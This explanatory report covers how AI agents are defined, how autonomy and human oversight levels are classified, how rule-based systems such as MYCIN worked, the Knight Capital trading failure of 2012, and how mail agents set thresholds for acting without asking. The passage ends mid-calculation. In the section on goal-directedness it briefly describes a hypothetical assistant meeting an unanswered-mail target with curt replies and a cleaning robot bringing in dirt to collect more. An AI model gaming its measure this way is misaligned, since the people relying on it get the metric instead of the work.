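# AI agents from written rules to deep learning, and how autonomy changes their risks

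## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to call one autonomous?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a task. The surroundings can be physical, like the street around a self-driving car, or digital, like a mailbox, a stock exchange or a folder of program code. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s, and for much of that time people wrote the rules for an agent's behaviour by hand. Today the behaviour mostly comes from training, which uses data or trial and error to set the very large number of adjustable values in a neural network, a kind of mathematical function. People have also become more willing to let agents act without asking first. The two changes often arrive in the same product, and people call both "autonomous", so it is easy to blame one for the risks of the other.

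### The loop of observation, policy and action

The standard definition comes from a textbook chapter. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, count as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and changes it through effectors, their word for the parts that act, such as a hand or a motor. Between the sensors and the effectors sits the policy, which turns observations into actions. As a formula:

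$$a_t = \pi(o_1, o_2, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes and $\pi$ is the policy. The policy takes the whole history as input because the right action may depend on something the agent observed an hour ago.

In principle, one could write any policy as a table with a row for every possible history, but Russell and Norvig point out that a table for chess alone would need about $35^{100}$ rows. A practical policy is a compact program that computes the right entry when it is needed, much as a calculator finds a square root with a few lines of arithmetic instead of looking it up in a list. Their skeleton for such a program stores the new observation in memory, uses that memory to choose an action, records the action there too, and passes it on for execution. The program runs again with each new observation.

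Suppose a small firm of piano tuners uses an assistant program to handle its incoming mail. The assistant can read and file messages, search the firm's calendar, and write and send replies. A customer writes that she can't make Thursday. Her message is an observation, which the policy maps to an action, a search of the calendar. The search shows that Friday at ten is free. This result is a new observation, which the policy maps to another action, a reply offering Friday. The reply changes the situation, because the customer now expects a tuner on Friday. Whatever she writes back will be an observation that would not exist without the assistant's earlier action. If the assistant misread the calendar, it now has to deal with a situation that includes its own error.

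The loop does not specify what form the policy takes. The firm could install a list of rules (if the subject line contains "invoice", forward the message to the bookkeeper), a formula that scores each message and acts on the high scores, or a language model that reads the message and writes out what to do next. All of these are agents. Russell and Norvig count even a clock as an agent, though a degenerate one, since it observes nothing and has only one thing to do. They meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

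Recent authors set stricter conditions for calling something an agent, but they disagree about what those conditions should be. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field and finds no standard definition. It notes that OpenAI emphasises independence from the user, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that a language model direct its own process and use of tools. The intergovernmental OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI", a term it reserves for groups of coordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Lassiter and Bent think the lack of a shared definition causes practical problems. They cite a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some users misjudged when they needed to take over and hesitated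 to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go. They may be right, though users can misjudge a product regardless of what its makers call it.

Some definitions count a system as an autonomous agent only if it can act without a human check. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, reserves "autonomous AI agent" for a system that a language model controls and that may act without human approval at each step. Under this definition, the piano tuners' assistant stops being an autonomous agent once the owner asks to see each reply before it goes out, and a rule-based version never qualifies, because no language model controls it. It is clearer to use "agent" for the loop, whatever runs it, and to treat the lack of approval as a separate fact about how people have set the agent up.

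### Two meanings of autonomy

Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" to mean independence from the designer. The more an agent's own experience determines what it does, the more autonomous it is. They give the example of a clock whose maker knows that the owner will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to move the hands by six hours that day. The clock shows the right time, but only because its maker knew about the trip. They say that a policy in the form of a finished table has "no autonomy at all".

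Russell and Norvig have an engineering reason to care about autonomy, because an agent that relies on built-in assumptions can fail when they stop being true. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away before the beetle gets there, it carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the hole. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there, and the beetle can't revise it. An agent that learns can revise its assumptions, so in Russell and Norvig's sense more learning means more autonomy. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes much the same definition from the 2021 edition of their textbook, so the definition, which dates from the 1990s, was still in use in 2023.

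Russell and Norvig mention in a footnote that people also call a machine autonomous when nobody is directly controlling it at the time. Roboticists use the word this way. Bekey's *Autonomous Robots* surveys more than 300 machines, from self-flying helicopters to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, that do their tasks without explicit human control. By Bekey's definition, a machine is autonomous if it can keep working for a long time with nobody operating it, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from this definition. A machine can meet it without ever having learned anything.

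Most current policy writing follows Bekey. *Recital 12*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, describes autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement and uses a different word, "adaptiveness", for systems that go on learning while in use. It excludes from the Act any system that only executes rules people have defined, but includes those that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. On a plain reading, a mail filter made only of hand-written rules could run unattended for years, and so be autonomous in Bekey's sense, without being an "AI system" in European law. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of legal frameworks, also bases its proposed definition on minimal human intervention once someone has set the objectives. The OECD's memorandum on the definition of an AI system, however, describes autonomy as how far a system can "learn or act without human involvement", which covers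 both learning and independent action.

From here on, this report uses "autonomy" in Bekey's sense, to mean how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its actions. It names Russell and Norvig wherever it uses their sense instead.

A system can be autonomous in one sense and not the other. A rule list that has sorted the piano tuners' mail unattended for fifteen years is highly autonomous by Bekey's definition but not at all by Russell and Norvig's. A newly trained network whose every reply waits for the owner's click is nearly the reverse. Learning can't explain any damage the rule list does, and if the network does damage, the cause may be a careless approver but not the lack of one.

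### Four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues, who study the harms that algorithms do, prefer the term "agency" to "autonomy" because "autonomy" combines properties that can vary separately. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly when several occur together, but decline to give a yes-or-no test for it.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal set by people without being told how. The rule about invoices specifies exactly what to do, while an instruction such as "get customers rebooked with as little fuss as possible" leaves the system to decide nearly everything, including which slot to offer and whether to mention the cancellation fee.

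They define directness of impact as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. A mail assistant that sends its messages has a much more direct impact than one that only saves them as drafts, even when the text is identical.

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it behaves as though someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective. A program that files messages by topic is barely goal-directed. An assistant that its makers have tuned to reduce the number of unanswered messages by six o'clock is much more so. The choice of measure then matters, because the assistant could also reduce that number by sending everyone a curt reply. Russell and Norvig made the same point about cleaning robots. If a robot is judged by how much dirt it collects, a clever one will carry dirt in so that it can collect more.

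Finally, long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions that reach far ahead. An assistant that treats each message separately does no such planning. It does some, though only over a few days, if it holds the Friday slot for the customer, reminds her on Wednesday, and offers the slot to the next person on the waiting list when she doesn't reply.

Of the four characteristics, directness of impact is closest to autonomy as Bekey defines it, and Chan and colleagues use the factory robot to show that autonomy can exist without agency. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no operator, yet they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. The example is good, but the justification is slightly odd, because confinement to a building isn't one of the four characteristics. A better reason, based on those characteristics, is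 that engineers have typically specified the robot's movements in advance, so there is almost no underspecification, and the robot plans nothing. The mail-room equivalent is an automatic reply that tells every correspondent the firm is closed until Monday. It goes out without anyone's approval but has little agency.

Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy differently. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention, loosely understood, and act on it, so an agent's agency grows with the tools it has. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has a web browser and a dozen other tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Chan and colleagues count the lack of human supervision as one ingredient of agency, whereas Feng and colleagues treat it as separate.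 Both agree that what an agent is able to do differs from what people let it do unchecked. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system an agent shifts no responsibility away from the people who build and run it.

### Where the person stands

Engineers use three phrases to describe a person's role in overseeing an agent. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. If every action needs approval, this is step-by-step approval. With a human *on* the loop, the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can step in. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody oversees the agent in real time, although someone may read the records later. Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring scheme for companies that build their own agents, rates these positions as low, medium and high risk respectively.

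How much control a person "on the loop" has depends on speed. The owner of the piano-tuning firm has real control over a batch of two hundred messages that the assistant sends over an hour, but none over a message that has already reached a customer. Being on the loop also requires being able to intervene. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested three versions of an agent that wrote messages for participants. The first needed their approval or edits before anything went out. The second sent everything itself, and participants could follow the conversation but not intervene, so they were out of the loop. The third worked mostly by itself but turned to the participant for critical decisions. That arrangement puts a human in the loop for some messages and out of it for the rest, so its safety depends heavily on whatever selects which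 messages go to the human.

Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale, with five levels that they name after the role left to the user.

| User's role | Who does what | The mail assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The owner answers her own mail and asks for a draft now and then |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point | The owner handles complaints, the assistant handles bookings, and they hand messages back and forth |
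| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The assistant runs the inbox and asks how the firm wants to treat late cancellations |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | The assistant answers routine mail alone and asks for a yes before it promises a refund |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch | The owner can read what the assistant did, or shut it down |

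Despite its name, the "approver" level is the second-highest level of autonomy, where the user sees only the exceptions. An agent that must ask before every action is near the bottom of the scale, however capable it is. Feng and colleagues also allow one AI agent to be the user of another, so an agent at the operator level may be taking orders from another agent rather than a person.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. They imagine asking one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, at each of the five levels to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts the five roles for regulated industries, and Liu and colleagues build them into their risk score, which automatically puts an agent at the observer level in the highest tier. *Separating Capability from Permission*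 (2026) proposes a rival scale, from "hands on" to "mind off", that grades how much an organisation is willing to answer for.

Separating autonomy from capability is convincing as a matter of design, but the separation is less clear in the measurement Feng and colleagues propose. They would run an agent on a task alone, then gradually increase the user's help until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help needed would determine its autonomy level. A low level could mean that the developers built the agent to consult the user or that it isn't good enough to manage by itself, and the test alone can't distinguish the two.

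Scales of this kind are older than language models. Liu and colleagues trace them to the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything without informing anyone. The step from 5 to 6 takes the person from being in the loop to being on the loop. The scale is the same whether someone wrote the machine's behaviour or the machine learned it.

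Where an agent's behaviour comes from is therefore a separate question from whether someone approves its actions, and there are real systems in all four combinations. MYCIN, an early medical program, advised doctors on infections. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, used software that placed orders on the stock market. The table sets these two systems beside two kinds of present-day agent. Its categories are approximate. A driverless taxi also contains a lot of hand-written code, and a programmer can move a coding agent from the left column to the right by switching off its permission prompts, without changing anything the agent has learned.

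| | A person approves the actions | Actions go ahead without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the behaviour** | MYCIN: recommends a treatment, and a doctor decides | Knight Capital's trading software: sends orders by itself |
| **Training produced most of the behaviour** | Coding agent with permission prompts: proposes a command, and a programmer allows it | Driverless taxi: steers and brakes with nobody at the wheel |

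## How did agents built from rules decide, and how did they fail?

In a rule-based agent, people write the policy as conditions and actions. The classic design is the production system, which *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* (Davis and King, 1977) traces to a 1943 proposal by Post. A production system has three parts: a working memory that holds facts about the current situation, a set of if-then rules, and an interpreter that decides which rule to apply.

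The interpreter runs in a loop. It compares the "if" part of each rule with the working memory (matching). If several rules match, it picks one (conflict resolution). It then carries out that rule's "then" part (firing), which usually changes the memory, and starts again. Rules don't call each other, so one rule can affect another only by changing the memory.

### Three rules and one message

Suppose the piano tuners' mail assistant has these rules, in this order:

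| Rule | If the memory contains | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | an unread message with the words "can't make" | change "unread" to "wants a new time" |
| Reply | a message marked "wants a new time" | offer the customer the next free slot and change the mark to "dealt with" |
| Alert | a message marked "wants a new time" and an appointment tomorrow | forward the message to the owner and change the mark to "dealt with" |

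On Wednesday a customer writes that she can't make Thursday. On the first pass only Sort matches, because Reply and Alert both need a mark that isn't there yet. Sort fires and adds the mark. On the second pass Sort no longer matches, but Reply and Alert both do. Only one of them can fire, because whichever fires first removes the mark. If Reply fires, the customer gets an offer of Friday at ten, but nobody tells the owner about the gap on Thursday. If Alert fires, the owner can fill the gap, but the customer is left waiting for an answer.

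Davis and King list five ways to resolve such a conflict. An interpreter that follows the order of the rules picks Reply, which comes before Alert in the list. One that chooses the most specific rule picks Alert, which has Reply's condition plus another. An interpreter can also rank the facts in memory, follow a separate chart of which rule takes precedence, or go by whatever is most recent. Choosing the rule with the newest fact wouldn't settle this case, because Reply and Alert both match the mark that Sort has just added. The same three rules can therefore produce two different assistants, and nobody could tell from the rules alone which one the firm has.

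These rules react to the present situation without looking ahead. STRIPS, a planning program from the early 1970s, planned sequences of actions. It described each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. Suppose the goal is to offer the customer a slot that nobody else can take. "Offer Friday" has the precondition that the firm is holding Friday for her. "Hold Friday" has the precondition that Friday is free, and its effects are that the firm is holding Friday and Friday is no longer free. A planner works backwards from the goal and finds that it must hold Friday before offering it. The plan can still fail if the program's description of the world is wrong. If a tuner has promised Friday to someone over the phone and hasn't written it down, the plan is logically correct, but the firm still books the slot twice.

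### MYCIN and the doctors

MYCIN shows how much rules could do in a difficult field. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis. It had 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of its builders' retrospective book on the project.

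The mail assistant starts from the facts and applies whichever rule fits, but MYCIN worked backwards from a question. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collected the rules whose conclusions concerned the organism's identity and checked their conditions. If a condition depended on a fact it didn't yet have, MYCIN made finding that fact a new goal and collected the rules for it. If no rule could establish the fact, it prompted the doctor for it. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

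MYCIN also treated conflicts differently. Its rules were matters of medical judgement, for instance that a certain kind of rod-shaped bacterium in the blood is likely to be *E. coli*, so several of them could reasonably point to different organisms. In general it ran every relevant rule and weighed the results, using a number called a certainty factor. Davis and King give its range as −1, for a fact that the evidence rules out, to 1, for a fact that it fully confirms. Each rule also had a factor, which recorded how much more strongly an expert believed the conclusion after learning that the conditions were true. For evidence in favour, the builders describe it as roughly

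$$\mathrm{CF} \approx \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and $P(h \mid e)$ the probability after it. If the evidence raises the chance of *E. coli* from 20% to 60%, the factor is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5, meaning that the evidence has removed half of the remaining doubt.

In practice, the experts' factors mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, so they were not really probabilities. The builders later called their attempt to justify the factors by probability theory flawed. The mixing did surprisingly little harm. The builders found that rule writers didn't need to care about the difference between 0.7 and 0.8, because MYCIN only had to find a group of organisms worth treating, not rank them exactly.

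*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods selected from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten sets without knowing who had written which or that one came from a computer.

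| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
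| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and there were just ten cases. The result supports roughly what Yu and colleagues concluded, that MYCIN's advice was about as good as a specialist's, but not that it was better. The judges also disagreed a good deal. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable. Because MYCIN worked from tidy summaries of old cases, the test couldn't show how well it would perform with a busy doctor at the keyboard.

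Doctors never got to use MYCIN that way. Its builders had meant to try it on hospital wards but stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978 without doing so. Few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions, and users couldn't volunteer an important fact before the program asked for it. Hospitals also didn't have the kind of computer it needed. The quality of its advice wasn't the obstacle, and the builders admit they had been naive to expect good performance and a real need to be enough to get it used.

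Even if doctors had used MYCIN on the wards, it would only have advised them, because its builders had modelled it on a consultant whom another doctor calls in. The opening message in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* describes a program designed "to advise you" on the choice of therapy. The treating doctor would still have made the decision and borne the legal responsibility, though if-then rules didn't require this arrangement.

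### What an overseer can see in the rules

Doctors are responsible for what they prescribe, so they need to know where advice came from, and a program built from rules can show them. When MYCIN asked for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed that rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain. Typing HOW showed which rules had established a fact. To answer these commands, the program only had to keep a list of the rules it had used. The builders also stored each rule's author, date and justification, along with any references to the medical literature, so a reader could in principle trace a recommendation back to the person who wrote the rule behind it.

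A person can trace an action to a rule without understanding why the rule is right. MYCIN's rules often skipped steps. A doctor might reason from a symptom through two causes to a diagnosis, while the rule went straight from the symptom to the diagnosis. The builders had assumed that rules good enough to treat patients would be good enough to teach students, but found that they weren't. They decided not to publish the rules as a medical reference because the rules were "not readable as text".

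Seeing what many rules will do together is harder still. Davis and King show this with a program that adds two single-digit numbers. In an ordinary programming language, it takes five short lines, which run in an obvious order. As a production system, it takes five rules, some with conditions that exist only to stop a rule from firing at the wrong moment. The program also writes new rules as it runs, and has seven more after adding 4 and 2. If a programmer moves the fifth original rule to the top of the list without changing the wording of any rule, the program can't add at all.

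MYCIN's way of weighing evidence avoided some of these problems with order, but its rules still interacted. The program ignored any conclusion whose certainty did not rise above 0.2, to avoid bothering doctors with remote possibilities. Two rules that each gave *Streptococcus* a factor of 0.1 were therefore not enough to put it on the list of possible causes. A doctor who wrote one of those rules might expect it to matter, but it had no effect unless other evidence supported the same conclusion. The builders say that people sometimes chose a rule's factor with the cut-off in mind, which means the rules weren't as independent as they looked.

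### Unforeseen cases and the cost of knowledge

Rules are also brittle. They can work well on the cases that the people who wrote them had in mind, but fail abruptly on others. The computer scientist John McCarthy once tested MYCIN by telling it that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a baby in the womb. MYCIN accepted this because it had a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, but no rule that they can't have amniotic fluid. Any doctor would have spotted the mistake without having learned a rule about it.

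The mail assistant is brittle in the same way. If a customer writes that she can't make out the tuner's handwriting on her bill, Sort finds the words "can't make" and marks the message as a request for a new time. The owner can add an exception for "can't make out", but Sort will fail again when another customer writes that he can't make the pedal stop squeaking. Each exception is easy to write after a failure, but the owner has to anticipate every failure or let customers discover them.

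Getting knowledge from experts was so slow that MYCIN's builders called it the "critical bottleneck" in building such systems. Experts rarely have their knowledge in the form of rules. They found it easier to correct the program on a particular patient than to describe in general how they worked, and their first attempts at rules were often too broad. A "knowledge engineer" had to interview them, turn their answers into rules, run test cases and come back with the mistakes. The builders tried to do without knowledge engineers and largely failed. When experts thought about a problem in different terms, the best solution anyone found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping all the rules consistent.

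The builders considered letting the program learn rules from examples but didn't have the resources to try. Learning rules this way would have been difficult even with money, because a conclusion usually came from a chain of rules, and when it was wrong, somebody had to work out which rules had caused the error.

Rules also need maintenance after they are written. Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to frequent updates. In one of their cases, the best treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. If nobody updates the rules, they become outdated as medicine advances. The same can happen to any program that people leave in place while changing what surrounds it, as it did at a brokerage firm in August 2012.

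### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges without anyone approving each one. SMARS was ordinary program code, not a production system, but it followed instructions that programmers had written, and learning played no part in what went wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

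SMARS often split a customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and sent these to different exchanges. It therefore had to count the shares it had already bought or sold, and stop when the parent order was complete. An old function called Power Peg had a counter for this. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its computers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken it, but nobody noticed for seven years because nothing switched it on.

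In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The programmers meant to replace Power Peg with new code, and they reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

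The new trading programme started on 1 August. Seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information didn't reach SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

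Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails, each mentioning SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", to a group of staff. Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read such messages when they came in.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. These people were on the loop, but they had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly.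 Orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew.

The case is strong evidence that software can do severe harm without having learned anything, if it acts at machine speed and no person reviews its decisions before they take effect. Requiring a person to approve the orders would not have caught the fault, because the 212 customer orders had nothing wrong with them and the child orders left too fast for anyone to check. The SEC pointed to other safeguards: a second technician to check the installation, a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, and a limit on the firm's total exposure that would automatically block further orders. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system responsible but didn't ask whether others could fail in a similar way. In 2013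 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to the markets.

Investigators could explain the failure in detail because it came from written code with a history. They could identify which function had lost its counter and in which year, which flag had switched it on, and which server lacked the new version, and each of these facts explained part of the failure. But this explanation came only afterwards. During the 45 minutes, Knight's staff misjudged the cause so badly that they removed the code that worked, and they did not use the 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg.

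## How did statistics and thresholds settle when a machine may act without asking?

A written condition either matches or it doesn't, which is why the piano tuners' Sort rule marked a complaint about handwriting as a request for a new time. A statistical policy instead gives each message a score, which estimates from past examples how likely an action is to be right. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any message that scores above it. In the 1990s, researchers working on mail and calendar software added a second, lower threshold, and the system asked before acting when a score fell between the two.

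### From a condition to a score

Suppose the owner finds 200 old messages containing the words "can't make", and 150 of them asked for a new time. On that evidence alone, the probability that the next such message asks for a new time is 0.75. Other features change the estimate. The name of a weekday should raise it, and the word "handwriting" should lower it. A linear classifier, one of the simplest statistical policies, gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features in a message, and converts the total into a probability. A training program sets the weights using messages that people have already sorted. People still choose the features and the threshold, but they no longer have to think of every exception.

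Now suppose the assistant scores how likely each message is to be junk, and deletes everything above a cut-off. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen to 1,000 messages, of which 200 are junk.

| Cut-off | Messages deleted | False alarms (wanted messages deleted) | Misses (junk left in the inbox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 170 | 4 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 81 |

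Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses. To reduce both, the firm would need a classifier that separates junk from wanted mail better. The cut-off of 0.5 gives the fewest mistakes, 22 in all. The owner might still prefer 0.99, which gives 82, because she would rather delete 81 pieces of junk herself than lose 15 more letters from customers. The choice depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, which the scores don't measure.

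### "Tell me" and "do it"

Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory let users decide when an agent could act without asking. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two agents, a mail clerk and a calendar manager, that learned by watching their users. Learning was meant to replace two older methods. In one, users write the rules themselves, so they have to notice that a rule would help, write it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. In the other, a knowledge engineer supplies the rules, which takes an enormous amount of work and produces an agent that doesn't adapt to anyone's habits. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to do better only where users repeat many of their actions and those actions differ from user to user.

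Their agent stored every situation it observed, together with the action the user took. Each situation was a list of features, such as a message's sender, the words in its subject line and whether the user had already replied. For a new message, the agent found the most similar situations in its memory, perhaps five. It measured similarity as a distance, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's past actions well. It then scored each action by how often the user had taken it in those similar situations, counting closer situations more.

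The agent also calculated its confidence in the winning action:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{predicted}} / n_{\text{predicted}}}{d_{\text{other}} / n_{\text{other}}}\right) \times \frac{n_{\text{total}}}{N}$$

Here $d_{\text{predicted}}$ is the distance to the nearest situation in which the user took the predicted action, and $n_{\text{predicted}}$ is the number of close situations in which she took it. The "other" terms are the same quantities for different actions. $N$ is the number of situations the agent consulted, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is how many of them were within a set distance. Confidence is therefore high when the user took the same action in many close situations, and low when she took different actions in them or when no stored situation is much like the new one.

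The user set two confidence thresholds for each type of action. The agent suggested an action if its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and added the action to a report the user could read later. Because each type of action had its own thresholds, a user could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

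Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent. The tests show that the method can learn regular habits, but not that it can safely handle someone's mail unsupervised.

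Maes presented the approach to a wider audience in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. According to Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the article, she saw two problems, competence (how the agent gets the knowledge it needs) and trust (how users come to feel comfortable delegating to it). Gradual learning was meant to help with both. An agent with an empty memory has low confidence, so it does almost nothing alone at first, and its user can see how it behaves before it takes on more.

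Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, pointed out that an agent of this design does nothing when its confidence is low, even if one quick question would settle the matter. In their example, an agent has learned to file messages from David Fleming in one folder and messages about a hockey pool in another. Fleming then writes about the hockey pool. The four nearest precedents split two against two, with total scores of 2.272 for the David folder and 2.201 for the hockey folder. If the agent consults only these four, Maes and Kozierok's formula gives a confidence of about 0.04, so the agent does nothing and the user has to notice. Fleming and Cohen proposed that the agent should ask in such cases if the value of an answer exceeds a "bother" threshold, also set by the user. Their measure of that value took account of how often the agent had interrupted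 recently. Less pressing questions would wait in a box at the corner of the screen.

Confidence in this sense is not a probability. In the example, a confidence of 0.04 doesn't mean that the David folder has a 4% chance of being right. The two candidates are nearly tied, so the chance is closer to a half. Similarly, a user who sets the do-it threshold at 0.9 can't conclude that nine in ten of the agent's unsupervised actions will be correct. She has to find a sensible setting by looking at the agent's record, and Maes and Kozierok suggested showing users a graph of past right and wrong predictions to help with this.

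### Deriving the threshold from costs and benefits

Real probabilities make it possible to calculate where the thresholds should be. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out twelve principles for software in which either the person or the program can take the initiative. He illustrated them with LookOut, a program he developed at Microsoft Research to work alongside the Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and accepted spoken answers such as "sure" or "go away".

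Horvitz considers four outcomes, because the system either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility $u$, a number for how good it is for the user. If $p$ is the probability that she wants the action, the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

$$EU(\text{don't act}) = p\,u(\text{don't act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{don't act, unwanted})$$

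The system should act when the first is larger. Write $B$ for the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, compared with not acting, and $C$ for the cost of acting when she doesn't. The two expected utilities are equal when $pB = (1-p)C$, so the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should act whenever $p$ is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 0.9.

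The threshold changes with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is worse for a user concentrating on another task, so $C$ and the threshold rise. On a large screen the window covers less of what she is doing, so the threshold falls. It also falls when she is in a hurry and needs the help more. Horvitz treats asking as a third option with its own utilities. Asking is usually better than acting if the user doesn't want the action, and slightly worse if she does, because it takes up her time. This gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. They serve the same purpose as Maes's tell-me and do-it thresholds, but are calculated from the utilities. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

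### The calculation for a deleted message

Suppose the piano tuners' assistant is deciding whether to delete a message, and $p$ is the probability that deleting it is right. A correct deletion saves the owner 0.5 minutes. A wrong one costs her 20 minutes of apologising and rebooking. A question costs 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, and leaving the message where it is costs nothing. The expected gains in minutes are

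$$\text{delete: } 0.5p - 20(1-p) = 20.5p - 20$$

$$\text{ask: } 0.5p - 0.1$$

$$\text{leave: } 0$$

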